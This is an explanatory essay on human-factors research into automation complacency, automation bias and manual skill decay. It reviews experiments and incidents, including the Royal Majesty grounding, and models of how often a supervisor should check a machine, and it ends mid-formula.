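# Are the warnings about overtrust and skill loss from automation overstated?

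## What the two warnings say, and what is disputed

Automation uses machines to do work that people once did by hand or by judgement, but it rarely removes people altogether. Pilots supervise autopilots, ships' officers supervise navigation computers, and chemical plant operators supervise the controllers that keep temperatures and pressures steady. The person's job shifts from doing the task to watching a machine do it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have given two warnings about this shift.

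The first warning is that people who work with a reliable machine come to trust it too much, stop watching it closely, and don't notice when it fails. The second is that people whose machine does a task for them get no practice at it, so they do it badly when they have to take over. Writers often mention the two together, but they are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes Kaber and Endsley, who listed over-trust in computers and the decay of manual control skill as different problems caused by leaving a person "out of the loop". A ship's officer might watch the instruments all night and still have forgotten how to navigate without them, while a pilot who flies by hand every weekend might ignore the autopilot on Monday.

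### Where the warnings came from

In 1976 NASA was running a new scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and air traffic controllers could report hazards. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) described its first quarter of operation and were already planning studies of the human problems that automation might bring. One item in the appendix to that document (NASA, 1976) shows why. The computer that processed radar data at the Miami control centre failed for five minutes, and so did the feature that should have marked the display as frozen. The controllers' screens looked normal, and nothing alerted them to the failure.

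Later researchers took their definition of complacency from the same reporting system. Gawron gives it as self-satisfaction that can lead people to drop their vigilance because they assume, without good grounds, that the system is in order. This definition combines a feeling, a behaviour and a verdict, so an investigator who finds the behaviour may assume the other two. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, sets out the case of critics who call the idea a folk model. They mean that it replaces one broad label ("human error") with another without breaking either into things that anyone could observe.

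Earl Wiener, an American psychologist who studied cockpit automation, had doubts about the word "complacency". In 1981 he presented a paper titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar (listed in *Complacency*, a page by the safety consultancy Aerossurance). He also called for experiments on the matter.

The classic statement of both warnings is five pages long. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, where an operator watches automatic controls and takes over in abnormal conditions. Her central complaint was about designers. A designer who thinks people unreliable automates whatever he can, and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of the tasks that he could not work out how to automate. (*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes the complaint further and treats the variability of human performance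 as an asset that the usual engineering remedies depend on.)

Bainbridge gave two reasons to doubt that people can monitor automation well. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, and someone must then notice if the alarm stops working. She also argued that operators will not monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

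Bainbridge argued that physical skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and no overshoot, while a beginner sends it swinging around the target, and an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge suffers too, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over in a hurry has no time to do this. A takeover also usually means that the process is already misbehaving and needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge also reported a concern about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor automated plants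 had been manual operators, and the plants were "riding on their skills", which their successors could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge's argument is strong, but it rests mostly on reasoning. She ran no experiment for the paper, and the studies she cited on manual control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than following experts through years of disuse. She cited no study for her claim about controls that had long been reliable. Her paper launched the worry that people check automation too little, but it also reports behaviour that points the other way. At one plant, managers had to stay through the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual. In a study by Ephrath, people with a computer aid still made the decisions themselves, and their performance got worse because checking the computer added to their work.

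### The terms, with one example

Some cars have a dashboard light that is meant to come on when a tyre loses pressure. Drivers can also check a tyre themselves with a gauge.

| Term | Meaning | Drivers and the tyre light |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A fault in the process that the machine watches or controls | A tyre has a slow puncture |
| Automation failure | An error of the machine itself | The light stays off although the tyre is soft, or comes on although it is sound |
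| Trust | A person's attitude or belief about how well the machine will perform, usually measured by questionnaire | A driver says that the light is nearly always right |
| Reliance | What the person does | The driver leaves the gauge in the garage |
| Complacency | Monitoring the machine less than some standard requires, so that a failure may go unnoticed | The driver uses the gauge once a year, and the standard is once a month |
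| Automation bias | Acting on the machine's output in place of one's own checking | The driver does nothing about a soft tyre because the light is off (an error of omission), or pumps up a sound one because it is on (an error of commission) |
| Detection rate | The share of automation failures that people notice, given that the automation has failed | The light misses four punctures and the drivers notice one of them: 25% |
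| Skill decay | Loss of a skill once held, through lack of use | A driver could once feel a soft tyre through the steering and no longer can |

Trust and reliance can differ. A driver who trusts the light may still use the gauge out of habit, and one who has little trust in it may never get round to checking. Complacency and automation bias overlap, because a driver who misses a soft tyre when the light is off shows both if the standard called for a check. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

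The detection rate is the easiest term to misread. Suppose the light misses one puncture in fifty. Out of 200 punctures, it misses four, and in three of those four the driver carries on unaware. The drivers' detection rate is then 25%, which measures how well they back up the light when it fails. Light and driver together miss 1.5% of all punctures, or three in 200.

Skill decay also differs from never having learned a skill. A young driver who has always had a tyre-pressure warning light may never have learned to feel a soft tyre. That driver would be no better at noticing one than a driver who had lost the skill, but would have no earlier skill for a refresher course to restore.

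### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the ship's owner, the cable connection of the satellite-positioning (GPS) antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. The autopilot could not detect the switch and stopped correcting for wind and current. For some 33 hours the ship drifted off its track while the map display showed it on course. The alarm for bad position data compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, and the two matched because both now used the same inputs. The board's full report, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997),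 describes the officers' missed chances to notice the error. They did not see the letters on the receiver that signalled the change. The board found that nobody was deliberately checking the GPS against a separate radio-based receiver that was available. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes without confirming it by eye. The second officer told the master that he had seen the next buoy, although he had not, and took no action when lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water ahead. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers believed they were. Nobody was injured, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

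Such a case is persuasive because the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also cited laboratory research for the view that people monitor automated systems poorly, and suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have made a second source seem unnecessary. The ship also had a problem similar to the one Bainbridge described with logs. The master had his officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS.

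But the same statement of probable cause lists inadequate training, deficient design and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. A false report to the master is more than a lapse of attention. A single grounding also can't show how often this kind of watchkeeping leads to an accident. Other crews may have kept watch the same way on voyages where the cable held, and investigators had no reason to write those up.

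### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how often a person should check an automated system, since calling someone complacent implies that they looked too seldom. The critics in SKYbrary's entry hold that an investigator must show that the person looked at the relevant information less often than was optimal, and that the optimum is very hard to establish for someone supervising a machine. A missed signal does not prove complacency, because a person can look at the right place and still fail to pick out something faint. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki developed this into a full critique, arguing that looking away from a reliable machine can be rational. Perfect attention cannot be the standard either. Bainbridge thought it humanly impossible to watch for rare abnormalities unaided, and Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, say that perfect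 vigilance in general is impossible too.

The warning about overtrust usually blames poor monitoring on trust, but Bainbridge explains it without relying on trust. In her account, operators' attention fades when little happens and the controls have long worked. The 2010 review finds complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Operators that busy may fail to monitor the machine regardless of how much they trust it.

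Critics also suspect that studies exaggerate how often people miss automation failures. The experimenter decides how often the machine fails, what other tasks participants must do and what counts as noticing a failure, and each choice can change the detection rate. Counts of accidents blamed on complacency are open to similar doubt, because they depend on a judgment someone made after the accident.

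Even a sound laboratory result may not apply outside the laboratory. In a 2001 experiment that Gawron describes, 40 undergraduates watched an automated system for failures while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand, in two 40-minute sessions. Those conditions are very different from those of an airline captain on a familiar route, or of someone who uses a partly automated car or an AI assistant every day. The 2010 review concluded that complacency appears in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. How well the studies of experts support that conclusion is a separate question.

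Hardly anyone doubts that people can lose skills. The open questions are which skills fade, how fast, and whether automation is responsible. Bainbridge distinguished manual control skills from the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, and there is no reason to expect them to decay at the same speed.

### What "overstated" can mean

A warning can be overstated because it is false. For example, drivers with tyre-pressure warning lights might still check their tyres as often as they should, contrary to the warning about overtrust. Showing this requires a defensible standard for how often drivers should check and a record of how often they do, or at least a comparison with drivers who have no light. Testing the warning about skill loss requires measuring the same people before and after a period without practice, or comparing otherwise similar people who practise different amounts.

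A warning can also be right about an effect but overstate its size. Drivers who rely on a warning light may neglect their tyres, for example, but this seldom matters if the light seldom fails. Even a well-designed laboratory study showing that neglect occurs can't settle whether it matters. That requires evidence, from something like ordinary conditions, on how often the machine fails, how often people miss the failure, and how much harm a miss causes. For skill loss, the questions are whether the loss is large enough to matter when someone really has to take over from the machine, and whether an hour of practice would undo it.

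The warning may also be right about what people do but wrong about why. Drivers may neglect their tyres because the gauge is awkward or they are short of time in the morning, not because they trust the warning light too much. To find out, researchers have to measure trust and checking separately in the same people, or change one and see whether the other changes too. If trust doesn't stop people from checking, telling them to trust the machine less will not make them check it more, and an employer would do better to give them time to check.

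## The case that people monitor reliable automation badly

Wiener described complacency in 1981 as a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion", not as laziness, and later researchers explained how a conscientious person could get into it. Someone who sees a machine get things right again and again turns to work that the machine doesn't do. This feels sensible, and nothing happens to correct it as long as the machine keeps working.

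Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, report that earlier work thought overconfidence led to poor monitoring only when combined with inexperience with the equipment, a high workload, fatigue, or poor communication among the crew or with the ground. The warning therefore applies most to a busy person with a dependable machine. Until the early 1990s, it was based on accident reports and reasoning.

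### Three tasks at once

Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist then at the Catholic University of America, and two colleagues ran the experiment that changed this. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), they tested 40 people on a flight simulation that ran on a personal computer. An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the method of the main part, in which 24 adults without pilot training did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. They moved fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, using pumps that sometimes failed. They also watched four gauges showing engine temperature and pressure, with an automated aid doing most of the work on this task.

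A fault occurred sixteen times in every ten minutes, when the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. If the aid detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the aid failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the pointer and press the right key. A fault that nobody caught cleared itself ten seconds after it began, so people could easily miss one without knowing it.

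For half the participants, the aid's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 of every 16 malfunctions caught (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%, although the 2010 review gives this figure as 52%). For the other half, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters turned the aid off for the last 20 minutes to imitate a total breakdown.

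People whose aid had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures on average, compared with 82% for people whose aid varied in reliability. The two groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but a gap soon opened and then grew. Both groups had done well, and about equally so, when they practised all three tasks by hand, so the people with the constant aid could spot a wandering pointer.

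In a second experiment, 16 people monitored only the gauges, with no target to track and no fuel to manage. They detected nearly all the automation failures whether the aid's reliability was constant or varied, so the failures were easy to see when people had nothing else to do.

The 1992 report explained the difference between the constant and the varying aid using psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form an attitude to a device when they first use it, and that attitude hardens if the device behaves the same way each time. An aid whose performance changes every ten minutes keeps giving users a reason to reconsider their attitude.

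The study rules out several other explanations. Everyone received the same instructions. People with the constant aid responded no faster or slower than the others, so they had not traded accuracy for speed. Tiredness can't explain the gap either, because people with the varying aid worked just as long and kept detecting most failures.

One result fits the warning badly. People whose aid always caught 87.5% of malfunctions did no worse than people whose aid always caught 56.25%, which the experimenters found somewhat surprising. The second aid was unreliable, missing seven faults out of sixteen, yet its users watched it poorly too. Strictly, the experiment shows that people stop watching a machine whose performance is *steady*, whereas the popular claim is that they relax because the machine is nearly perfect. With only about six people at each constant level, though, the experiment could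 easily have missed a real difference. Singh and colleagues describe a later study, from 2005, in which the level of reliability did affect detection.

The instructions may also have lowered detection in both groups. The experimenters told participants that the gauges would be automated and that they should focus on tracking and fuel, while also supervising the aid and catching whatever it missed. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore following part of their instructions. Both groups heard the same wording, so it can't explain the difference between them.

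### An earlier experiment that found no loss

Four years earlier, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had looked for the same effect and found little evidence of it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students monitored a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had an aid that pointed out such pairs. These students knew it would miss a few and that catching those was an important part of their job.

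The aid missed two conflicts per student, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. The researchers expected the aided students to search less and so miss more. But the aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts the aid missed, and the unaided students caught 36 of them. The two groups also rated their attentiveness, boredom and tiredness similarly.

Parasuraman and his colleagues attributed this null result to the lack of competing tasks. Their own participants had to turn from the tracking and fuel tasks to check a gauge, while the students had only the radar to look at. The details of the radar task make this explanation more convincing. Students in both groups also had to watch for aircraft whose altitude reading had turned into three Xs, and the two groups spotted these equally fast. Anyone looking for the Xs was already reading the altitudes that would reveal a missed conflict,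 so the aid gave the students little reason to look elsewhere.

This explanation was still proposed after the results were known, although the experiment with the gauges alone supports it. Forty missed conflicts per group are also too few to rule out a moderate loss from the aid, but enough to make a gap as wide as 33% versus 82% very unlikely on that task.

The two results seem to conflict with Bainbridge's argument that people can't keep watching when very little happens. On her account, people with nothing to do but watch should be the worst monitors, and in the gauge experiment they were the best. But something happened on those gauges about every 40 seconds, unlike on the empty night shift she had in mind. Researchers also disagreed about workload. Singh and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Braby, Harris and Muir for the view that a low workload could lead to complacency, while Parasuraman,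 Molloy and Singh held that complacency differed from boredom and needed a substantial workload. Boredom and competing work may both harm monitoring, but the experiments with three tasks provide evidence only about competing work.

### The first failure

Thackray and Touchstone did find one difference between their groups. When the aid missed its first conflict, the aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to notice it, against 14.1 seconds for the unaided students. For the conflict near the end, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable. Researchers call this the first-failure effect, in which people deal worst with the first failure of a machine that has always worked for them, and do better once they know it can fail.

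The times don't fit the label neatly. The aided students were hardly faster at the second failure than at the first. The gap closed because the unaided students slowed down by about ten seconds, as people generally do late in a long watch. The first failure may have made the aided students more alert and kept them from slowing down too, or the aid may have made them as slow from the start as everyone becomes when tired. Two failures per student are too few to tell which.

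The effect matters because real machines fail much less often than laboratory ones. The user of an aid that misses two faults every ten minutes gets constant reminders that it can fail, while a pilot might meet a particular failure once in a career, so only the response to that first failure matters. Critics can say that we can learn little about reliable machines from an aid that fails so often, but defenders of the warning conclude that rarer failures should make monitoring worse. The 1992 report suggested that complacency could limit how well people cope with a total breakdown even if the aid's reliability had been between 99% and 100%.

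Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1996 by letting the automation fail only once in a session. People who had other tasks to do still monitored it poorly, so frequent failures had not produced the original result. But because each person contributes only one hit or miss, researchers can't tell a lucky glance from careful monitoring.

In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues tested 20 people in a simulated car on an automated highway, where the system controlled the speed and the distance to the car in front. In one emergency the system failed to keep that distance, and only half of the drivers took over as they needed to. This is important evidence because it comes from a different laboratory and a different task. But a driver who doesn't brake has not necessarily stopped watching. Someone may see the gap closing and wait for the system to act, since it always has before. That driver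 would still be relying too much on the system, but telling them to watch the road more closely would not solve the problem.

### Could the display, the training or the people be to blame?

In the 1993 experiment, people might have missed failures simply because the gauges were at the edge of the screen and they were looking at the tracking task in the middle. Singh et al. (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, therefore moved the gauges to the centre. Twelve people who were not pilots did the same three tasks, six with an aid whose reliability was constant at 87.5% and six with one whose reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Monitoring was again poor only with the constant aid.

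Singh and colleagues conclude from this work that the problem is a failure of attention rather than where people look. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because moving a display to the middle of the screen makes it easier to look at but doesn't prove that anyone looked. Metzger and Parasuraman later used a more direct test when they recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers.

More practice did not solve the problem either. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman had people practice all three tasks by hand for either 30 or 60 minutes before turning on the aid. The longer training did not improve monitoring, and detection was still worse with the constant aid than with the varying one. In the 2005 study, people with longer training detected slightly more failures, but the difference was not statistically significant, and detection fell as the sessions went on. In a companion experiment,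 giving participants feedback on their performance did not improve detection.

All this practice made people better at doing the tasks by hand but did not show them the aid going wrong. Someone who has spent an hour tracking a target has no new reason to doubt the machine that monitors the gauges. The results therefore provide little evidence about training in which people experience failures of the aid, which Bahner and colleagues tested later.

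The participants in most of these experiments were also novices. Singh, Parasuraman and others gave the simulation to pilots and found that they too were poor at noticing when the automation failed. Galster and Parasuraman reported a similar problem in 2001 among private pilots who were qualified to fly on instruments. Being a licensed pilot evidently doesn't prevent the problem, although a pilot in a laboratory simulation is not doing his usual job with his usual equipment.

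One change that did help was having people briefly take over the automated task. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people worked with an aid of constant 87.5% reliability, and some had to take the gauges back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. A tone and a message warned them 30 seconds ahead. The switch came at a fixed time for one group, and for another only if a person had detected fewer than 55% of the automation failures so far. These groups and a third one had detected failures at about the same rate before the switch, and detection improved afterwards. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, also report that both ways of timing the switch improved monitoring.

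Some of the most useful evidence for defenders of the warnings is that people who had been missing failures caught more of them after ten minutes of manual work, with the same aid and the same other tasks. Their earlier monitoring was therefore not the best they could do while handling three tasks at once. Short periods of manual work are also cheap for employers and designers to try.

Much of this evidence comes from a few collaborators who used versions of the same simulation, often with very small groups. They repeated the result enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. The repetitions are weaker evidence that the result would hold for a different task, and on that question the highway experiment is more informative than another experiment with the simulated gauges.

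### Complacency as a shift of attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Parasuraman and the German psychologist Dietrich Manzey, explains complacency mainly as an active shift of attention, rather than as idleness or smugness. A person with several tasks has too little attention for all of them. The target drifts if nobody holds the joystick, and the tanks run low if nobody works the pumps, but the automation usually handles the gauges. So the person moves attention from the gauges to the manual tasks.

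This account fits the main results. People who only have to watch the gauges detect nearly every failure because nothing else competes for their attention. People with three tasks have a reason to look away, and if the aid always behaves the same way, they have no reason to look back. A lapse usually has no visible consequence because the aid was working anyway, so the habit of not checking grows. In the gauge experiment, even a missed failure cleared itself after ten seconds.

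Another experiment in the 1992 report supports the idea that the tasks compete for attention. When the computer took over the tracking or the fuel management, people who were watching the gauges themselves responded to malfunctions faster. They were apparently more accurate too, though that gain fell just short of statistical significance. Automating one task frees attention for the others, so when the gauges are automated, people watch them less.

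Incident reports also show failures of monitoring. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the major problem, most often because of distraction by another task. Overreliance on automation was a separate category and accounted for fewer cases. Gawron's example is the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in December 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light and believed the autopilot was holding the aircraft level, and they did not notice that it was slowly descending. Reports of this kind can't separate the effect of trusting the autopilot from the effect of being distracted by a problem that seemed more urgent, and the categories depend on how the analysts interpreted each report.

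### What the defenders claim beyond this

Moving limited attention to the work that most needs it sounds sensible, and Parasuraman and Manzey's account is already close to that of the critics. They also accept that calling someone complacent requires a standard for how often to monitor. Singh, Tiwari and Singh are less careful. Introducing an experiment with 120 people, they define automation-induced complacency as an "inability to detect an automation malfunction", which includes no such standard and counts every missed failure as complacency.

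The defenders still hold that people shift their attention too far. Their best evidence is that neglecting the gauges does not seem to have helped people with their other tasks. If people with the constant aid had ignored the gauges to concentrate on those tasks, they should have done them better than people with the varying aid, who watched the gauges well. But Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in tracking or fuel management, and there was no sign of such a trade-off in the 1997 experiment with the central display either. Apparently people could have watched the gauges much better without doing worse at their other tasks.

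That argument would be decisive if the measures could detect a small gain, but they may have been too imprecise. In the 1992 companion experiment, fuel management varied so much from person to person that even a benefit from automating other tasks was not statistically significant. Such variation could have hidden a modest improvement in tracking or fuel management. The experimenters also didn't measure effort, and watching three things closely for two hours may strain someone even if they do none of them worse.

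The defenders can also point out that people who had worked with the constant aid were slow to start looking again when the experimenters turned it off, even though looking away may have been reasonable while it worked. All 16 malfunctions now needed a human response, so a rate of checking that was sensible for two failures every ten minutes would be far too low. These people did improve, but in the remaining 20 minutes they did not reach the level of those who had worked with the varying aid. A critic could answer that people need time to find out that a machine has changed, and that those who had seen their aid vary from the beginning had a head start.

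Finally, the defenders claim that attention can lapse even while people look in the right place, so counting glances may underestimate the problem. They also usually say that trust helps start the shift. Bailey and Scerbo examined this link more directly in their experiments on trust and monitoring. The evidence from the three tasks does not establish it, because the experimenters varied how consistently the aid behaved and counted the failures that people caught. People might stop checking a steady machine out of habit, without believing that it was especially good.

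## The argument that looking away can be rational

Anyone who says that people pay too little attention to a reliable machine needs some idea of how much would be right. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied attention, and Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers had not worked this out. They argued that experimenters had counted the failures people missed, when a claim of complacency depends on how often people looked. Moray developed the argument in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003).

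Suppose a nurse looks after six patients, one of whom has a pump that delivers a drug automatically. Each look at the pump takes time away from the other patients. A source of information that seldom changes needs few looks, because the last reading is probably still right. The more reliable the pump is, the fewer looks it needs for this reason. The nurse does best to glance at a reliable pump now and then and spend the remaining time on patients whose condition changes quickly.

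A nurse who does this will sometimes miss a fault, because even on a perfect schedule the pump can stop just after one check and start again before the next. A missed fault therefore does not prove complacency. Only checking less often than is best for that person in that job would prove it.

Moray called an observer who samples at the optimal rate "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered. A complacent observer samples less often, and a sceptical one more often. Scepticism looks like a virtue in many experiments. A nurse who stares at the pump all night will catch every fault in it but neglect five other patients. If a researcher counts only the pump faults each nurse notices, the sceptical nurse scores best and the eutactic nurse looks slightly careless.

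Some later researchers have included the standard for monitoring in their definition of complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as "sub-optimal monitoring" of automation. Anyone who uses that definition has to say what optimal monitoring would be.

In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki also objected that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault. If a pump stops silently and shows only a small symbol, even a nurse who checks it as often as she should can miss the change. Her managers can tell her to be more vigilant, but then she has to check other patients less. An alarm would solve the problem without taking her attention from them. This is a good reason to be careful with the label, but it doesn't show that operators usually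 check often enough, since poor design and too little checking can occur together.

The claim that even a good observer will miss things predates the dispute about complacency. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) treated a person as a channel that handles one source of information at a time while the others wait. Someone with a single source and no distractions would detect nearly everything. With two or more independent sources, one will sometimes need checking while the person is busy with another, and the event may be over before they look. The 1993 result for people who had only the gauges to watch fits this account.

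### Senders's gauges and the sampling theorem

The sampling theorem in communications engineering gives an exact form to the idea that slow sources need fewer looks. Engineers describe a fluctuating signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If the highest frequency is W, regular samples at a rate above 2W are enough to reconstruct the whole signal. Suppose the fastest wave in a gauge's movement takes ten seconds to complete a cycle. Someone who reads the gauge at regular intervals, slightly more often than every five seconds, can in principle work out everything the pointer did in between. Someone who reads it less often can mistake a fast movement for a slow one.

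John Senders, an American psychologist, proposed in 1964 that an ideal observer would look at each instrument at this rate. He also estimated how long each look should take. A gauge that swings over a wide range, or that the observer must read precisely, gives more information per look and so needs a longer one. If A is the typical size of the swings and E is the error that the observer can accept, the share of time that a gauge takes up is

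2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C),

where K is the time needed per unit of information and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes. A designer can add up these shares across an instrument panel. If they come to more than one second per second, nobody can watch the whole panel properly, however conscientious they are.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the looking rates on five undergraduates, who watched four gauges for an hour a day over 30 days. The pointers moved at random, with top frequencies of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cycles per second, and the students pressed a key when any pointer crossed a limit. A camera filmed their eyes for three minutes of each hour. Looks per second rose almost in a straight line with the gauge's frequency, W, at 0.05 + 2.44W, which is close to the theorem's 2W.

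Moray used the result to question a famous study of pilots. Paul Fitts and his colleagues had recorded where 40 pilots looked as they landed, and used the number of looks at each instrument to measure its importance. Moray suggested that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments whose pointers moved fastest. Nobody can check this, because Fitts's team did not record how the pointers moved.

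People's looking no longer matched the theorem closely when Senders used six gauges. Five high-school students, each with at least ten hours of training, looked at each gauge at a rate of 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the slowest gauge more than three times as often as the theorem calls for, and at the fastest only half as often. Senders thought that people forget the state of slow gauges. The extra looks need not be irrational, since a person who has forgotten a reading is as uncertain about the gauge as if its pointer had moved.

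Eisma and colleagues repeated the experiment with six gauges and 86 university students, using a modern eye tracker, and found nearly the same pattern of looks. They also counted how many crossings the students caught, allowing half a second either side. The students caught only about half, although monitoring was their only job. They did worst on one of the slowest gauges, in the middle of the screen's top row, catching 16% of its crossings. Yet in that layout they looked at the slowest gauge about once every four seconds, roughly four times as often as the theorem requires.

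That is good evidence for Moray and Inagaki's claim that a low detection rate doesn't necessarily mean people looked too rarely. It isn't conclusive, because it is hard to judge exactly when a slow pointer crosses a line, so some students may have seen the crossing but pressed the key too early or too late. The result also suggests that the theorem is a poor standard for this task, since looking often enough to reconstruct a pointer's movement would still not be often enough to catch it crossing a line.

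### What the theorem leaves out

Senders chose the frequencies of his gauges, but nobody can look up the highest frequency of a hospital pump, and a machine that fails abruptly may not have one. A display that reads "working" for months and then jumps to "failed" contains waves of every frequency, because only very fast waves can produce a sharp jump. Taken literally, the theorem would then require endless looking. On a looser reading, the display changes about once a year and needs only two looks a year. Neither answer helps a nurse decide how often to check the pump.

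Senders and colleagues also noted that the ideal observer of 1964 reconstructs the signal, while most real observers only want to know whether it has gone outside acceptable limits. The students with the four gauges were also checking for such deviations. According to the report, their results fitted the theory partly because every gauge had swings of the same size and the same margin before a deviation counted. Under those conditions, looks logically had to be proportional to frequency, so the straight line is weak evidence that people sample as the theorem says.

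The report offers a rule for observers of this more realistic kind, in which the time of the next look depends on what the last one showed. Let Y be the last reading, measured from the gauge's normal value, L the limit, and σ the typical spread of readings. Let ρ be the correlation between a reading and one taken some time later, which falls as the wait gets longer. The best forecast of the later reading is ρY, with an uncertainty of σ√(1 − ρ²). The observer should look again when

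ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L,

where a larger n means less willingness to risk a miss. Take a spread of 1, a limit of 1.6, n = 2 (about a 2% risk) and a correlation that fades with a time constant of 60 seconds. If the gauge reads exactly normal, the next look is due in about 31 seconds. If it reads 0.8, halfway to the limit, the next look is due in six or seven.

People seem to behave somewhat like this. The 86 students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a pointer close to the limit as at one 45 degrees away. But the rule is little help with a machine that shows no sign of trouble until it fails. The nurse's pump looks the same a minute before it stops as it did the previous week, so she has to decide from what she knows about pumps in general.

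The theorem also assumes that looking takes no effort and that all misses are equally bad. Someone who has to cross the ward to read a display should read it less often than someone who can see it from a chair, and people should check a pump that delivers a heart drug more often than a lamp. Several researchers included these differences in their models. In the 1960s Jaime Carbonell proposed that the risk of each instrument grows with the time since the last look, and depends on the chance that it will go past a limit and the harm if it does. In his model, the observer should always look next at the instrument with the greatest risk.

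In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), the American engineer Thomas Sheridan modelled a supervisor who adjusts a system according to the last reading. As the reading gets older, it becomes a worse guide to the present, and the gain from the adjustment falls. A fresh reading restores the gain, but each look carries a penalty. The best interval gives the highest average gain after subtracting these penalties, and if the penalty for looking exceeds the value of the information, the best policy is not to look at all. The theorem cannot produce that answer for any signal that changes. Eisma and colleagues point out that nobody had tested Sheridan's model with eye-tracking equipment. They do describe small experiments by Fleetwood in which the time people spent on each gauge changed with the points they could earn and with a delay before they could see a new gauge.

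A later model, SEEV, predicts where people will look in a workplace with several displays. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how much a display stands out, and effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to happen there, and value is how much the task it serves matters. In the version that Wickens (2021) presented in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk about automation failures, the chance of a look is simply

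salience − effort + expectancy + value.

The replication of Senders's experiment shows how much effort affects where people look. The number of looks rose by 1.00 for each unit of frequency when the fast gauges were in the middle of the screen, but by only 0.44 when they were at the edges. The students had the same task and the same set of speeds to watch in both layouts, so the layout can account for much of what looks like good or bad judgement about where to look. This supports the charge that calling operators "complacent" blames them for other people's designs.

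However, SEEV describes how people look, while calling them complacent implies that they should have looked differently. Expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere, and effort is a good reason to look less. But a flashing light draws some attention even when it means nothing and deserves none. Wickens notes that people rarely sample a display that seldom changes and sits at the edge of their view, even when it is valuable, and he uses the model to predict complacency. A critic could use the same prediction to argue that such displays should get few looks. Settling the matter requires weighing the burden of looking against the harm from missing something.

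### Two illustrations

The numbers in both examples are invented, and the costs could be in any unit. The first concerns failures that last until somebody sees them, such as a pump that stops and stays stopped. Failures occur at a rate of r per second, each second that one goes unseen costs c, and each check costs k. If the observer checks every T seconds, a failure goes unseen for T/2 seconds on average. The total cost per second is therefore

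rcT/2 + k/T.

Frequent checks make the second part large and infrequent checks make the first part large. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

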